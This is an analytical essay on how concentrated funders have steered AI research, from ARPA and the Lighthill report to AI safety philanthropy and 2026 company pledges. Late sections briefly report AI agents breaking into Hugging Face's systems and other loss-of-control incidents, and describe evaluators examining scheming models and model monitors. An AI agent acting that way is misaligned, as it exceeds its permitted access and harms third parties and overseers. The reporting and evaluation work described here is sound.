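Keyword counts can also show a subject in decline when the work on it hasn't decreased. If a funder comes to dislike a term, researchers can drop it from their proposals and continue the same experiments under another name.

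## Past cases in which a few funders redirected AI research

The studies of medical grants show how scientists respond when one programme or call for proposals changes, but they can't show what happens when an agency that pays for most of a field changes its view of the whole field. American and British agencies have changed their views of AI several times since the 1960s. In each case it helps to know how large the funder's share was, what it changed, how researchers responded, and whether anyone else replaced the money.

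### How ARPA built up the field

AI started without a dominant funder. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop on AI at Dartmouth College. The foundation's staff had doubts and pressed them to widen the list of participants, but the foundation gave them $7,500, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing. Over the next few years the Air Force and the Navy funded modest projects in Pittsburgh, and a military-funded laboratory at MIT gave McCarthy and Marvin Minsky a room, two programmers and a secretary.

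AI funding rose sharply after the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an office for computing research in 1962. ARPA concentrated its AI money on MIT, Carnegie Tech (now Carnegie Mellon), Stanford and, from 1966, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). At least nine other universities formed a second tier. MIT's Project MAC alone spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, or roughly $770,000 a year, about a hundred times the Dartmouth grant.

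ARPA provided most US funding for AI from the 1960s to the 1990s, although no percentage seems to exist for the early years. Researchers had few alternatives. The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) estimates that the federal government provided the vast majority of university funding for computing research. In Emerson's terms, the AI centres therefore depended heavily on one office.

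For the first ten to fifteen years, that office rarely used its power over research topics. J.C.R. Licklider, its first director, justified AI as a key to better military command systems, but he defined it so broadly that researchers could work on almost anything from theorem proving to graphics. ARPA decided how much AI research was done and where, and mostly let the researchers it funded decide the rest.

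This changed after 1969. Lawrence Roberts, the office's new director, gave AI its own budget line, which brought closer scrutiny. Congress also passed the Mansfield Amendment that year, which barred the Defense Department from funding basic research without a direct and apparent military use. The three main universities lost little money, but they now had to write interim reports and show tangible results. The NSF filled part of the gap by taking over several of the department's basic computing programmes.

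The amendment is a rare example of outsiders using a law to change what a dominant AI funder did. They wanted to reduce the military's influence over university science during the Vietnam War, and the effect on AI was incidental.

AI had been a collection of small projects for the six years after Dartmouth, and without ARPA it would probably have stayed that way for longer. The National Research Council goes further and credits the agency with creating a scientific discipline. Its evidence includes interviews with leaders of AI research centres, who had good reason to think well of the agency. But Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI at Carnegie Tech, recalled that nothing like ARPA's effort had been in their "wildest imaginings", and the centres' growth is not in dispute.

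### Machine translation and speech recognition

From the mid-1950s, American agencies funded research on translating Russian by computer. By 1964 the Defense Department, the NSF and the Central Intelligence Agency were the main funders, and they jointly set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee, which reported in November 1966.

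*ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) explains that the committee judged the research almost entirely by whether it would save the government time or money on translation, and that it did badly by that test. The government used only about 300 of its 4,000 contracted translators in an average month. The Air Force's machine system took 109 days to deliver a document, largely because people had to correct and produce the final text, while outside contractors took at least 65 days. The committee calculated that for any document with more than 20 readers, human translation was cheaper than having everyone work through uncorrected machine output.

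*Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, a chapter of the committee's National Academies report, puts spending at "some $20 million" over ten years. Hutchins thinks American machine translation research received closer to $12–13 million. Conferences, the committee's own costs, a British group and a linguistics project account for less than $1.6 million of the difference. The rest depends on his estimate that much of the Air Force's money went on computer equipment, so the lower figure is uncertain too.

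After the report, the US government provided no substantial funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Other scientists also concluded that the subject was hopeless, and an interest in it became almost shameful. A funder's verdict can therefore affect people who never applied to it for money. In the formula for expected change, this would be a high value of *m*, the imitation term.

The timing weakens the usual claim that one report killed the field. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had already ended in 1962, and Harvard's in 1964. Georgetown University, whose system the committee criticised by name, had received no funding since 1963. Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. The German company Siemens revived the Texas project in 1978, and research also continued in Europe and Japan. American agencies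 could nearly end the research, but only in their own country.

The committee had also recommended more money for computational linguistics. It argued that computers could transform the study of language, and Pierce urged the NSF to fund the field on a fairly large scale. Hutchins describes no increase comparable to the cut, and he believes that the report damaged American work on several languages at once. The agencies could follow the advice to cut funding simply by not renewing grants.

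Pierce was no more hopeful about speech recognition. In 1971 Roberts ignored a committee that Pierce chaired and committed $3 million a year for five years to building systems that could understand continuous speech. Roberts wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words from any speaker, but his advisers reduced this to 1,000 words from a few speakers in a quiet room. A Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the target and may have beaten it, but nobody had agreed in advance on the details of the tests. Some of DARPA's managers decided that the programme had failed, and the agency cancelled the planned second five years.

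Speech research survived this much better than American translation research had, partly because IBM was also paying for it. James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical speech recogniser at Carnegie Mellon with DARPA's support, moved to IBM in 1975, then to a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, and in 1982 started their own firm. DARPA resumed funding speech research in 1984 and gave the Bakers a contract in 1986. Their general-purpose dictation program for continuous speech went on sale in 1997, 26 years after Roberts's first grants.

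The Bakers' method used probabilities instead of rules of grammar, and one account describes it as very different from mainstream AI at Carnegie Mellon. If DARPA had insisted on the mainstream approach in 1971, it might have excluded the one that worked. When the agency resumed its funding, it ran annual tests on shared material. The tests attracted groups from around the world that DARPA did not fund and gave it influence over their research, much as popular datasets influence researchers now. Every participant quickly adopted the best techniques, though the tests may also have narrowed the range of methods people tried.

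### Lighthill and the Alvey programme

The Science Research Council was the main funder of university science in Britain, according to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Around 1971 its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a mathematician with no background in AI, for an independent view of the field. Lighthill spent about two months reading and corresponding, and Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that he charged £491.40 for 39 days' work.

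The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains Lighthill's survey of AI and replies from researchers. Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" category between them, whose main activity was building robots. He accepted the case for automation and brain models, but he thought the bridge work had been the most disappointing and its purpose was unclear. This mattered because, by his account, AI was a coherent field only if the bridge existed. Without it, the council could fund automation as engineering and brain models as biology.

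Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, describes a decade-long "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics. He mentions no large replacement for the council's support in those years. By the early 1980s his department, the country's main centre for AI, had four academic staff. *Contemporary Cybernetics* summarises an official evaluation which found that Britain then had very few AI scientists and probably only one department able to do serious research.

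But Lighthill may not have changed the council's mind. Agar shows that the council steered him early on towards what it expected, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council seems to have been worried about costs. The council also knew that the senior researchers at Edinburgh were quarrelling, and one of the three founders had left in 1970. Howe presents the invitation to Lighthill as the council's reaction to this discord. Some reorganisation was therefore likely whatever Lighthill wrote. In 1982 Lighthill claimed that the changes after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish.

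Research also continued at Edinburgh after 1973. The department developed an influential version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and began teaching undergraduates. Two of its leading theorists moved to the computer science department in 1979, so a count of AI researchers might have missed them.

Prolog later helped bring the money back. It strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build intelligent computers, and fear of Japanese competition then led the British government to start the Alvey programme in 1983. Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, gives the planned cost as about £350 million over five years. Hansard (1984) puts the government's share at around £200 million. The government would pay for at most half of any industrial work. If it paid for exactly half of that work and all of the academic work, these figures imply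 about £300 million of research in industry and £50 million in universities.

That budget covered all of Alvey, including chips and software. The academic part started slowly, with £6 million from the research council in 1984–85 and £11.4 million budgeted for the following year, according to Hansard (1985). Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018) explains that leading AI academics called their part of the programme "intelligent knowledge-based systems", partly to avoid the stigma of Lighthill's report. Searching grant titles from the time for "artificial intelligence" would therefore underestimate the revival.

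Academics responded quickly. Edinburgh's AI department grew from four academic staff to 15, and its new master's course produced 40 to 50 graduates a year. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a review in 1982 that recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. The official evaluation called the AI part of Alvey a big success in reviving the field. Alvey did not give Britain a computer industry to rival Japan's or America's, which was a large part of the reason for funding it.

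### DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative

In 1983, responding to a period of enthusiasm about AI, DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative and committed $1 billion to it over ten years. The programme was to produce a computerised assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy. About 60% of the money was for industry.

The National Research Council reproduces federal AI budgets for 1984 to 1988, which give DARPA's exact share. The DARPA figures combine basic and applied research.

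| Millions of dollars | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal AI research | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Strategic Computing | 49 | 63 | 116 | 92 | 115 |
| DARPA, including Strategic Computing | 77.6 | 112.1 | 179 | 179.5 | 187 |
| DARPA's share | 73% | 71% | 71% | 70% | 68% |

In 1984 DARPA's share of federal AI funding alone contributed 0.54 to the HHI, so the money was as concentrated as if it came from fewer than two equal-sized funders. DARPA supplied 91% of the federal money for applied AI research and about half of the money for basic research. These figures exclude companies' spending on their own work.

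Other agencies' combined AI spending tripled from $28 million to $87 million over the same four years, while DARPA's grew 2.4 times, so there is no sign that DARPA's spending displaced theirs. They may have followed DARPA's lead, or they may have reacted to Japan as DARPA did. The figures don't show which.

The initiative also attracted a lot of private investment, which didn't last as long. New firms sold expert systems, which use a large set of rules to imitate a specialist's reasoning. They also sold expensive computers built to run Lisp, the language McCarthy had designed for AI. Cheaper general-purpose workstations soon destroyed the market for Lisp machines. Users found that expert systems often failed when their knowledge went slightly out of date. Contractors on the main military projects had trouble meeting their milestones.

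Total federal funding still rose by 7% in 1988, although popular accounts often date the collapse of this boom to about 1987. The clearest early sign of trouble was in DARPA's funding for basic AI research, which fell from $44 million to $36 million that year. The larger change came later. *Computer technology*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the initiative, which disappeared into a programme for supercomputers and networks after about 1990. Between 1991 and 1996, DARPA's budget for basic information science, which included AI, fell from $35 million to $22 million a year. AI therefore lost its favoured position more gradually than machine translation had.

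According to the review, calling the whole effort a failure is misleading. That seems fair, since the programme paid for graduate students and better hardware and restarted DARPA's speech research. But a funder with clear goals, several hundred million dollars and about 70% of the federal money still couldn't get intelligent machines built on schedule.

### The Canadian programme on neural networks

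The case people cite most often in favour of small funders is the programme on neural computation that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started in 2004. Most AI researchers had lost interest in neural networks by then. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto led the programme, and its members included Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Yann LeCun in New York. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students built the neural network that won the ImageNet contest.

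The programme paid for meetings and some research support, while its members' universities kept paying their salaries. Retrospective accounts usually put the budget at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, though this is an unaudited, order-of-magnitude estimate. Even if the true amount was a few times higher, it was no more than DARPA spent each year on speech recognition in the early 1970s, even before adjusting for three decades of inflation.

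Other funders supported the same people. Canada's national science agency gave grants to Hinton and Bengio. The telephone company that owned Bell Laboratories had paid for LeCun's work there on networks that read handwritten digits, and DARPA paid for some of his work on robot vision after 2004. CIFAR's money therefore supplemented their other funding, and all three would probably have gone on studying neural networks without it.

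Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, which was outside the programme, used graphics processors to train neural networks that won image-recognition contests in 2011. So if Hinton's group had given up in 2004, somebody else would probably have demonstrated the power of deep learning within a few years.

The 2012 result also depended on ImageNet and cheap computing power, neither of which CIFAR had paid for. Fei-Fei Li's group in the United States had built ImageNet by paying people online to label photographs, and the contest supplied about 1.2 million of these for training. Hinton's students trained their network on two graphics cards in five to six days. Its five best guesses left out the correct label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. No grant could have produced that result in 2004, because neither the photographs nor suitable chips were available.

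CIFAR more plausibly influenced when deep learning advanced and who worked on it. Its regular meetings let a scattered group exchange methods that conference reviewers tended to dismiss, and probably helped the members attract students. When the data and chips became available, a trained group was ready to use them. This could have brought deep learning forward by a year or two, and it may be why so many of the field's later leaders came from Toronto and Montreal. Most of the evidence is the members' own recollections, and there is no comparison group of similar researchers whom CIFAR turned down.

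### Why cutting is easier than building

Machine translation in the United States and AI in Britain both shrank after their dominant funders turned against them. Speech recognition suffered less because a company was already paying for some of it. A funder's share seems to matter most when nobody else wants to fund the same work, as Emerson's account would predict.

However, the funders chose to cut research that was already disappointing people. Machine translation was slow and poor in 1966. Several groups had given up before the committee reported, and two of its members were former translation researchers who had become disillusioned. Comparing the years before and after a cut attributes the effects of this disappointment to the funder. A sudden cut to a healthy line of work would be a better test of a funder's influence, but none of these cases provides one.

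Funders have a weaker record of making a technology work than of ending projects. Three powerful agencies favoured machine translation for a decade without getting a working translator. That case and Strategic Computing both count against the idea that a dominant funder can make a technology work. Speech recognition did succeed, but only after DARPA had stopped funding it and then resumed, and with important contributions from IBM. An agency can stop funding a project by itself, but a working translator in 1966 would have required computers and collections of text that did not exist.

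Dominant funders were much better at producing researchers than at delivering products by a fixed date. ARPA turned a few small projects into large centres whose graduates spread through other universities, and Alvey nearly quadrupled the academic staff of Edinburgh's department. Producing researchers is the more relevant success for someone who wants more people to study a neglected subject. But both programmes could build on people who already knew the subject, and ARPA kept paying for decades.

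These cases are also a skewed sample, because reviews that changed nothing are mostly forgotten. People remember Lighthill's report because British AI declined afterwards. The National Research Council's history includes one example of a forgotten review. In about 1960, an internal report at IBM, one of the first companies to support AI, argued strongly against backing the field broadly. IBM's interest cooled, but ARPA began funding AI two years later and the field grew faster than before. Researchers also disagree about whether Lighthill's report influenced American research. The sociologist James Fleck thought it had sharpened the focus of American work, and it may have helped to move DARPA's money out of robotics. The computer scientist Saul Amarel said "it didn't affect this country".

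Hardly any of the large funders acted because outsiders had urged them to. Pierce and Lighthill were outsiders to the agencies, but the agencies had asked for their advice. Uninvited advice had less effect. In May 1973 Nils Nilsson of SRI and ten other American researchers sent Flowers a letter about Lighthill's report, and a colleague at SRI sent another in June, according to Agar's notes. British AI still declined over the next decade.

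Researchers persuaded the Rockefeller Foundation and CIFAR, both small funders of AI. This is consistent with the invented example in which a small foundation was the better one to approach. But two famous successes can't show how often such approaches work, because foundations have presumably also made many $7,500 grants for summer workshops that are now forgotten.

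## Attempts to turn AI research towards its long-term consequences

Since 2014, people who share Muehlhauser and Sinick's concern have tried to redirect AI research, first by funding it through grants, and later by changing what a leading conference asks of its authors and by pressuring the heads of a few companies.

### Early grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, announced that Elon Musk had given it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Nearly 300 teams applied, and that summer FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 of them. Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The average award was about $190,000, roughly a twentieth of what Myers thought it would cost to move a medical scientist by 30%, so FLI was probably paying mostly for work by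 people already close to the subject.

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* credits these grants with starting the growth of small technical projects in 2016. It assumes that FLI's grant holders spent 37% of their money that year, which would be about $2.6 million. Total spending on AI safety rose by about $3.3 million between 2015 and 2016, so FLI may have paid for most of the increase. But spending exaggerates how much the field grew. Several researchers left MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute for much higher salaries at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which raised total spending without adding researchers.

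Some of this would have happened without FLI. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had drawn attention to the subject in 2014, and company laboratories were starting to hire their own safety researchers. Comparing the winners with applicants who narrowly missed out would show how much difference the money made, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Open Philanthropy later approached the NSF, whose budget Muehlhauser and Sinick had examined, and in 2023 the two launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme of about $20 million over two rounds. Applicants had to study the safety of a whole system that contains machine learning, including how it behaves in conditions its designers didn't expect. The NSF ran the competition with its usual outside reviewers. It has said that it spends more than $700 million a year on AI, so the programme's roughly $10 million a year was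 less than 1.5% of the total.

In this case an outside donor got the NSF, a large public funder, to open a small safety programme, but only by sharing the cost. Nobody knows whether the NSF would have started something similar alone. It has remained interested, and now works with DARPA to run AI Forge, a programme on the robustness and control of AI systems and on interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs. By 2026, however, the NSF had many other reasons to care about these subjects.

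The Alignment Project of Britain's AI Security Institute is a fund whose backers include the competitors Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, as well as Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of a former head of Google. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a regularly updated list from the grantmaking platform Manifund, puts the fund at more than £27 million. None of these backers has published the size of its contribution, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies added money or redirected grants they would have made anyway.

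### How concentrated safety funding is

Manifund estimates what each of thirteen funders gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. Many of its figures are best guesses from public information. The shares and indices in the table are calculated from these figures.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | 2026 (expected), $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
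| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5% |
| Seven others | 32 | 6% | 138 | 7% |
| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |
| Top-3 share | | 89% | | 78% |
| HHI | | 0.54 | | 0.33 |
| Effective number | | 1.8 | | 3.0 |

By this measure, AI safety philanthropy in 2025 was as concentrated as federal AI funding was in 1984 because of DARPA. Coefficient Giving's share depends on what one counts. The $409 million includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and excluding that fund raises the effective number of funders to 2.1. The $1 billion for 2026 also covers catastrophic risks other than AI. If only half of it went to AI safety, Coefficient Giving's share would be 37% and the effective number 4.8. Under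 any of these assumptions, the funding is becoming less concentrated.

Some of the funders on the list also get money from the same donors. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, and in 2026 Moskovitz is also giving $29 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and about $5 million to the first round at another funder, Lightcone Commons. Counting by donor instead of by organisation raises the couple's share to about 56%. Some money appears twice because one funder on the list gives to another. For example, Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which makes its own grants.

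The $1 billion figure comes from a post by Muehlhauser, who moved from MIRI to the foundation after writing the 2014 argument. His later career suggests a different route to influence from the one he and Sinick described. They had hoped to persuade organisations that already paid for most AI research, but most of the money for safety came from donors who had no large AI programme to redirect and who built a separate field with its own funder. FLI's grants in 2025 came to $7.08 million, about 1% of the field's total spending that year. It had awarded a similar amount in 2015, which was more than the whole field spent that year.

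The OpenAI Foundation, the second-largest funder on the 2026 list, is new and owns a large stake in OpenAI. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, its term for preparing society for AI's risks. It had not published a list of these grants by 1 November, and Manifund's figure of $250 million for the foundation includes a guess about what would follow. In October Nvidia committed computing power to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which it valued at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year.

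Donors differ in how they handle such ties. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI companies, but said in October that by default it would donate the shares to a malaria charity, so that it had no financial interest in firms its policy grants might affect. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends heavily on OpenAI's success. It could still pay for research that leads to slower development, but doing so might reduce its assets.

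### Counting companies and academics

The list of funders omits what companies spend on their own safety teams, which could change the ranking. OpenAI hasn't published what share of its $19.18 billion R&D spending in 2025 went to safety. If the share was more than 2.1%, OpenAI spent more on safety than Coefficient Giving did. At 3%, it would have spent as much as all the listed funders together, and including OpenAI would cut Coefficient Giving's share of the total from 72% to 36%.

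Published research is only a weak guide to how much of AI companies' research is about safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* measured safety's share of what the companies publish, but called the link between that and its share of all their research dubious. A company might publish its safety work to help its reputation and keep most of its other research secret, which would make safety's share look larger than it is.

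A forum post from 2020, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, argued that counts of the field also left out most of the relevant work at universities. It estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and multiplied this by the fraction of their work that might help with controlling very advanced systems:

$$r = (c \times o \times l) + (s \times l)$$

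Here *c* is the fraction of AI work that makes systems more capable, *o* is the share of that work that also makes current systems safer, *s* is the fraction of AI work aimed directly at making current systems safer, and *l* is the share of work on current safety that also helps in the long term.

Suppose that *c* is 0.9, *o* is 0.05, *s* is 0.02 and *l* is 0.2. Then *r* is 0.013, and 90,000 academics would do as much relevant work as 1,170 full-time researchers. The post discounts this by 80% because academics are mostly trying to do something else, which leaves the equivalent of 234 researchers. A review counted about 110 dedicated AI safety researchers who published in 2019. With these invented inputs, universities would have contributed about twice as much as the dedicated researchers.

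The answer depends largely on how much the academics' work is discounted. One commenter thought that the dedicated researchers did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. If so, the academics in the example contributed as much as 47 dedicated researchers, which implies a discount of 96%. He argued that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people with other aims won't solve its central problems by accident. Another commenter pointed out that nobody would call animal welfare well funded just because many academics study animals.

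The disagreement affects who seems worth persuading. If nearly all of the useful work comes from people who set out to make AI safer, a few foundations pay for much of the field outside companies. If work on robustness or transparency is even a fifth as useful as that intentional safety work, public agencies are among the main funders of AI safety, and most of the researchers have never applied to a safety foundation.

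### The share of papers about safety

*Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, found that safety research made up about 2% of all AI research between 2018 and 2023. That is about 45,000 papers with English titles and abstracts. The number published each year grew by 312% over the period, but the rest of AI research was growing quickly too. An earlier study by the same group also found 2%. In that study, safety research made up 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones from 2017 to 2021, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*.

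Papers on AI safety, broadly defined, come from a very large number of groups. ETO's *AI safety* page, which covers 2019 to 2024, credits the United States with 11,829 papers, or 21% of the total, implying about 56,000 worldwide. Carnegie Mellon University leads with 646 papers, just over 1%, and the ten most productive organisations together contributed to at most 8%. This research is about as scattered as the rest of AI research, although funding for dedicated safety work looks highly concentrated.

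The 2% is hard to use as a test of the 2014 hope because a paper on the long-term social consequences of AI could easily fall outside ETO's definition. *How we define AI safety tools* includes robustness, explainability, bias and alignment, which all concern whether a system does its job without harmful side effects. It excludes less direct effects, and its example of excluded work is an article on how large-scale use of AI might eventually destabilise some kinds of government.

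*How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives more recent figures for three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. It used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers they accepted from 2019 onwards. It defined safety more narrowly than ETO, putting fairness, truthfulness and general reliability in separate categories. Safety's share of papers still rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with an especially large increase between 2023 and 2024. The 2026 figure doesn't include NeurIPS.

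This is a real change in what researchers at these conferences study, unless a great many authors have relabelled their work. But few of the 2,328 safety papers concern society. Interpretability accounts for 657 and training models to behave as intended for 457, while policy and governance account for 26 and strategy and forecasting for eight, together about 1.5% of the total. People who study those last subjects often publish elsewhere, so there is more of that work than these counts show. Still, the growth at these conferences has mostly been in work on making models more reliable, controllable and easier to understand, which companies also need to do to sell them.

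The same analysis searched the papers for links to known safety organisations and funders. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the next most common philanthropic funder appears in ten. Papers with some link, including an author at a laboratory such as Google DeepMind, rose from five in 2019 to 150 in 2026. Papers without any link rose from four to 804, about 85% of the total growth. Without the linked papers, safety's share of the 2026 conference papers would still have been about 7%.

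Grants could have contributed more than this suggests. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the links to organisations, and papers don't show who paid for a researcher's training a few years earlier. Dedicated researchers may also have started topics that others took up, which the formula for expected change would count as imitation. But the largest rise followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when thousands of researchers had access to capable language models whose faults were easy to find and interesting to study. That would have attracted people to the subject without any foundation's help, and the data can't separate this effect from that of grants.

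### A rule for authors

NeurIPS tried to change research with a rule instead of money. From 2020, it required broader-impact statements that covered possible harms, although authors could say that the question didn't apply to theoretical work. The rule cost the organisers almost nothing. Authors submitted about 9,500 papers in 2020, so if each statement took an hour, writing them all took about five years of one person's work.

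Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from the accepted papers. They found that authors tended to say more about benefits than harms, and concluded that the conference needed to give clearer guidance and better incentives. Writing a careful statement did little for a researcher's career, and admitting a serious risk might count against the paper. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, on which authors report whether they have discussed possible negative effects on society and answer questions about limitations, data and computing power. They can answer "no" and give a reason.

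The statements don't seem to have changed what people studied. A paragraph on impact wouldn't make a technical paper count as safety research under ETO's method or the classification of conference papers, so the rule can't have inflated those figures. ICML and ICLR did not impose the same requirement in 2020, yet all three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers. If the rule had redirected much research, the share at NeurIPS should have been higher. Researchers who publish there could have carried new interests to the other conferences, but then the main rise would probably have started before 2023.

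The rule may have had other benefits, such as getting some authors to think about misuse for the first time or giving reviewers a reason to raise it. These benefits are worth having for so little effort. But the rule applied after authors had chosen a topic and finished their experiments, which was late to influence either.

### Pledges from a few companies

Companies can also remove rules they have set for themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's leaders already worried about the long-term consequences of AI, so the change is consistent with the idea that competition limits how far a company can act on its concerns.

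In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and other companies then admitted to similar behaviour by their own agents. That month, employees of AI companies called for restraint in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, as a first step towards coordinating the pace of development. Anthropic committed to this step, and Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same.

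The similar titles are weak evidence that the letter influenced Amodei. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) mentions that researchers had left Anthropic and spoken publicly about existential threats from the technology, which may also have influenced him. Employees have a kind of leverage that outside campaigners lack, because a company depends on staff who are hard to replace.

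On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), describes a single page of voluntary commitments to controls, audits and outside evaluation. President Trump called the approach "self-policing".

Concentration made these agreements easier. One chief executive answered another within a day, and representatives of most of the American frontier developers could meet in one room. But none of the three documents required a company to spend a set share of its research budget on any particular kind of work.

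### What the evaluators received

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company computers and office space, and can publish assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

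OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, and each has different work to do.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models | Sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
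| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms for two of the groups. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

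Critics mainly object to the limits on whom the evaluators can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety group, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to speak to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

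OpenAI had also dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. The company disputed this and said all three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. One of the two wrote on X, in a post quoted by CNBC, that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, so such fear would make their work harder whichever account of the dismissals is right.

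On 3 December the signatories of the White House accord agreed that each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. An outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but the accord remains voluntary and there is no penalty for missing a date.

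### Research priorities or statements

The evaluators' access goes further than a statement, because people with knowledge and some right to publish are now inside two of the companies. But their task is to check the safety of models that the companies had already decided to build. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may not achieve much if the findings have little influence on development decisions. The effort is also small, since Apollo's six people working for four months amount to two person-years. Even at $1 million per person-year, that would cost less than OpenAI spent on research and development in an average hour of 2025.

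Evaluators could still affect research indirectly. If METR found a fault in a large training run, OpenAI might assign people to fix it, and a published finding could attract academics to the problem. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that outside researchers also need structured access to records of how AI systems behave in use, probably with legal protection for the companies that provide them. The embedded programmes concentrate on training, testing and internal use, so they may add to knowledge about alignment but do little for research on AI's effects on society.

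A company that really changed its priorities would change the share of staff or computing power it gives to safety and long-term questions. No company has published that share from both before and after September, and a plan to hire an auditor doesn't show it.

The incidents probably explain much of the timing of the pledges. People had been warning companies about advanced AI for more than ten years, and before July Anthropic had been loosening its commitment to pause. The pledges came within two months of the Hugging Face attack. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI as acting under political pressure, and OpenAI linked its programme to the White House accord. In the week OpenAI announced the programme, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

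The evaluators were already doing this kind of work before the incidents. METR (2026) had published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report in May, and Apollo had tested OpenAI's methods for preventing models from scheming. Without the attack, this work would probably have continued on a smaller scale and with less access. Because of those earlier projects, the companies had experienced groups to call on when the incidents suddenly created a need for outside evaluators. Safety funders had helped to pay for some of these groups, including Apollo, which Manifund lists among the grantees of a Berlin foundation.
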